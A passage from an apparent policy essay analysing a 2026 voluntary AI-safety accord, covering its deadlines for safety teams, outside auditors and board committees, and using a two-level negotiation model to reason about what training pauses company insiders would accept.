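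The accord originally had no dates, so a company could have done nothing for a year without clearly breaking it. In early December the companies agreed on deadlines with Trump's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
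| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| An attempt to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

None of these dates had passed by 6 December, when Stan wrote about them. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last promise is only to aim for a meeting. Still, the dates make the accord easier to test, because in January anyone will be able to ask each company whom it has hired.

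Hiring an auditor is much easier than acting on the auditor's findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord's outside assessments a loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited audits and stands to gain from stricter rules, but a company that chooses its own auditor may well prefer a lenient one.

Suppose an auditor reports that a company's controls don't work and that fixing them would delay its next model by three months. The board committee would have to choose between accepting the delay and leaving the controls unfixed. As with the debtor government's austerity programme, the real test of ratification comes after the signing. The companies' insiders have barely begun to ratify the accord.

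The accord might also change who can refuse later pledges. A board committee that received outside reports could resist a chief executive who wanted to restart training early, or support one who wanted to delay a model against the sales team's wishes. Such a committee would be weaker at Meta, where Zuckerberg can replace the directors. This effect is still only a possibility, but it is the part of the accord that a one-player model describes worst, since such a model has no place for a new body inside the company.

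### Why short, reversible steps reveal so little

No chief executive is known to have wanted to keep a promise in these episodes that insiders then blocked, and no evidence has emerged that a particular group shortened a pause. The simpler model is therefore enough to explain what outsiders know about 2026. This gives the two-level account little support but does not refute it, because the steps were too small to provoke much refusal from insiders.

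Companies also choose which pledges the public sees. Suppose a company's leaders consider ten pledges in a year and drop four as too demanding after talking privately with the board. The other six pass without trouble. An outsider would see six successes and no failures, and might conclude that insiders accept whatever their leaders propose. Putnam expected negotiators to drop such proposals, so we can learn little about the dropped ones from a clean public record.

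Accepting a short pause also rules out few possibilities. Suppose an observer thinks the longest pause a company's insiders would accept is equally likely to be 3, 8, 12, 26 or 52 weeks. Learning that they accepted six weeks eliminates only the 3-week limit, which raises the chance that they would accept 26 weeks from 40 percent to 50 percent. Learning that they accepted 20 weeks would eliminate the three lowest limits and raise that chance to 100 percent.

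The losses that might cause a refusal mostly come later. In six weeks, few large customers can switch to a rival, engineers still have useful work, and Anthropic's cash is hardly affected. We can't infer from this how the same people would behave after six months, with rivals selling better models and staff shares losing value. Lifland thinks that making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement. Six weeks is less than 4 percent of even a three-year slowdown.

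Insiders' approval of a reversible pause shows only that they were willing to let it begin, since they can call for a restart before it has run its full length. With a = 4 and c = 0.5, the invented company's investors would accept a firm commitment to a matched pause of up to 8 weeks. If they could end the pause at any time, they would end it after 4, because a fifth week would lower its value to them from 8 to 7.5.

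Finishing a reversible pause would be better evidence than announcing one. Under the same formula, the sixth week adds a − 11c, so investors who could have stopped the pause but let the sixth week go ahead must have a/c of at least 11. They would therefore accept a firm commitment to at least 11 weeks. This reasoning applies only to people with the power to end the pause, and Anthropic's outside shareholders do not have that power.

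Anthropic's decision in January could therefore be more informative than its announcement in November. If Amodei says that security is still inadequate and wants to wait, but the company starts training anyway, that would be the first good example in 2026–27 of the failure that the two-level account predicts. If the company extends the delay to 20 weeks and the board and key staff accept it, they will tolerate a longer delay than many people assume. The result the company has planned for, in which Amodei declares himself satisfied and training begins on time, would be the least informative.
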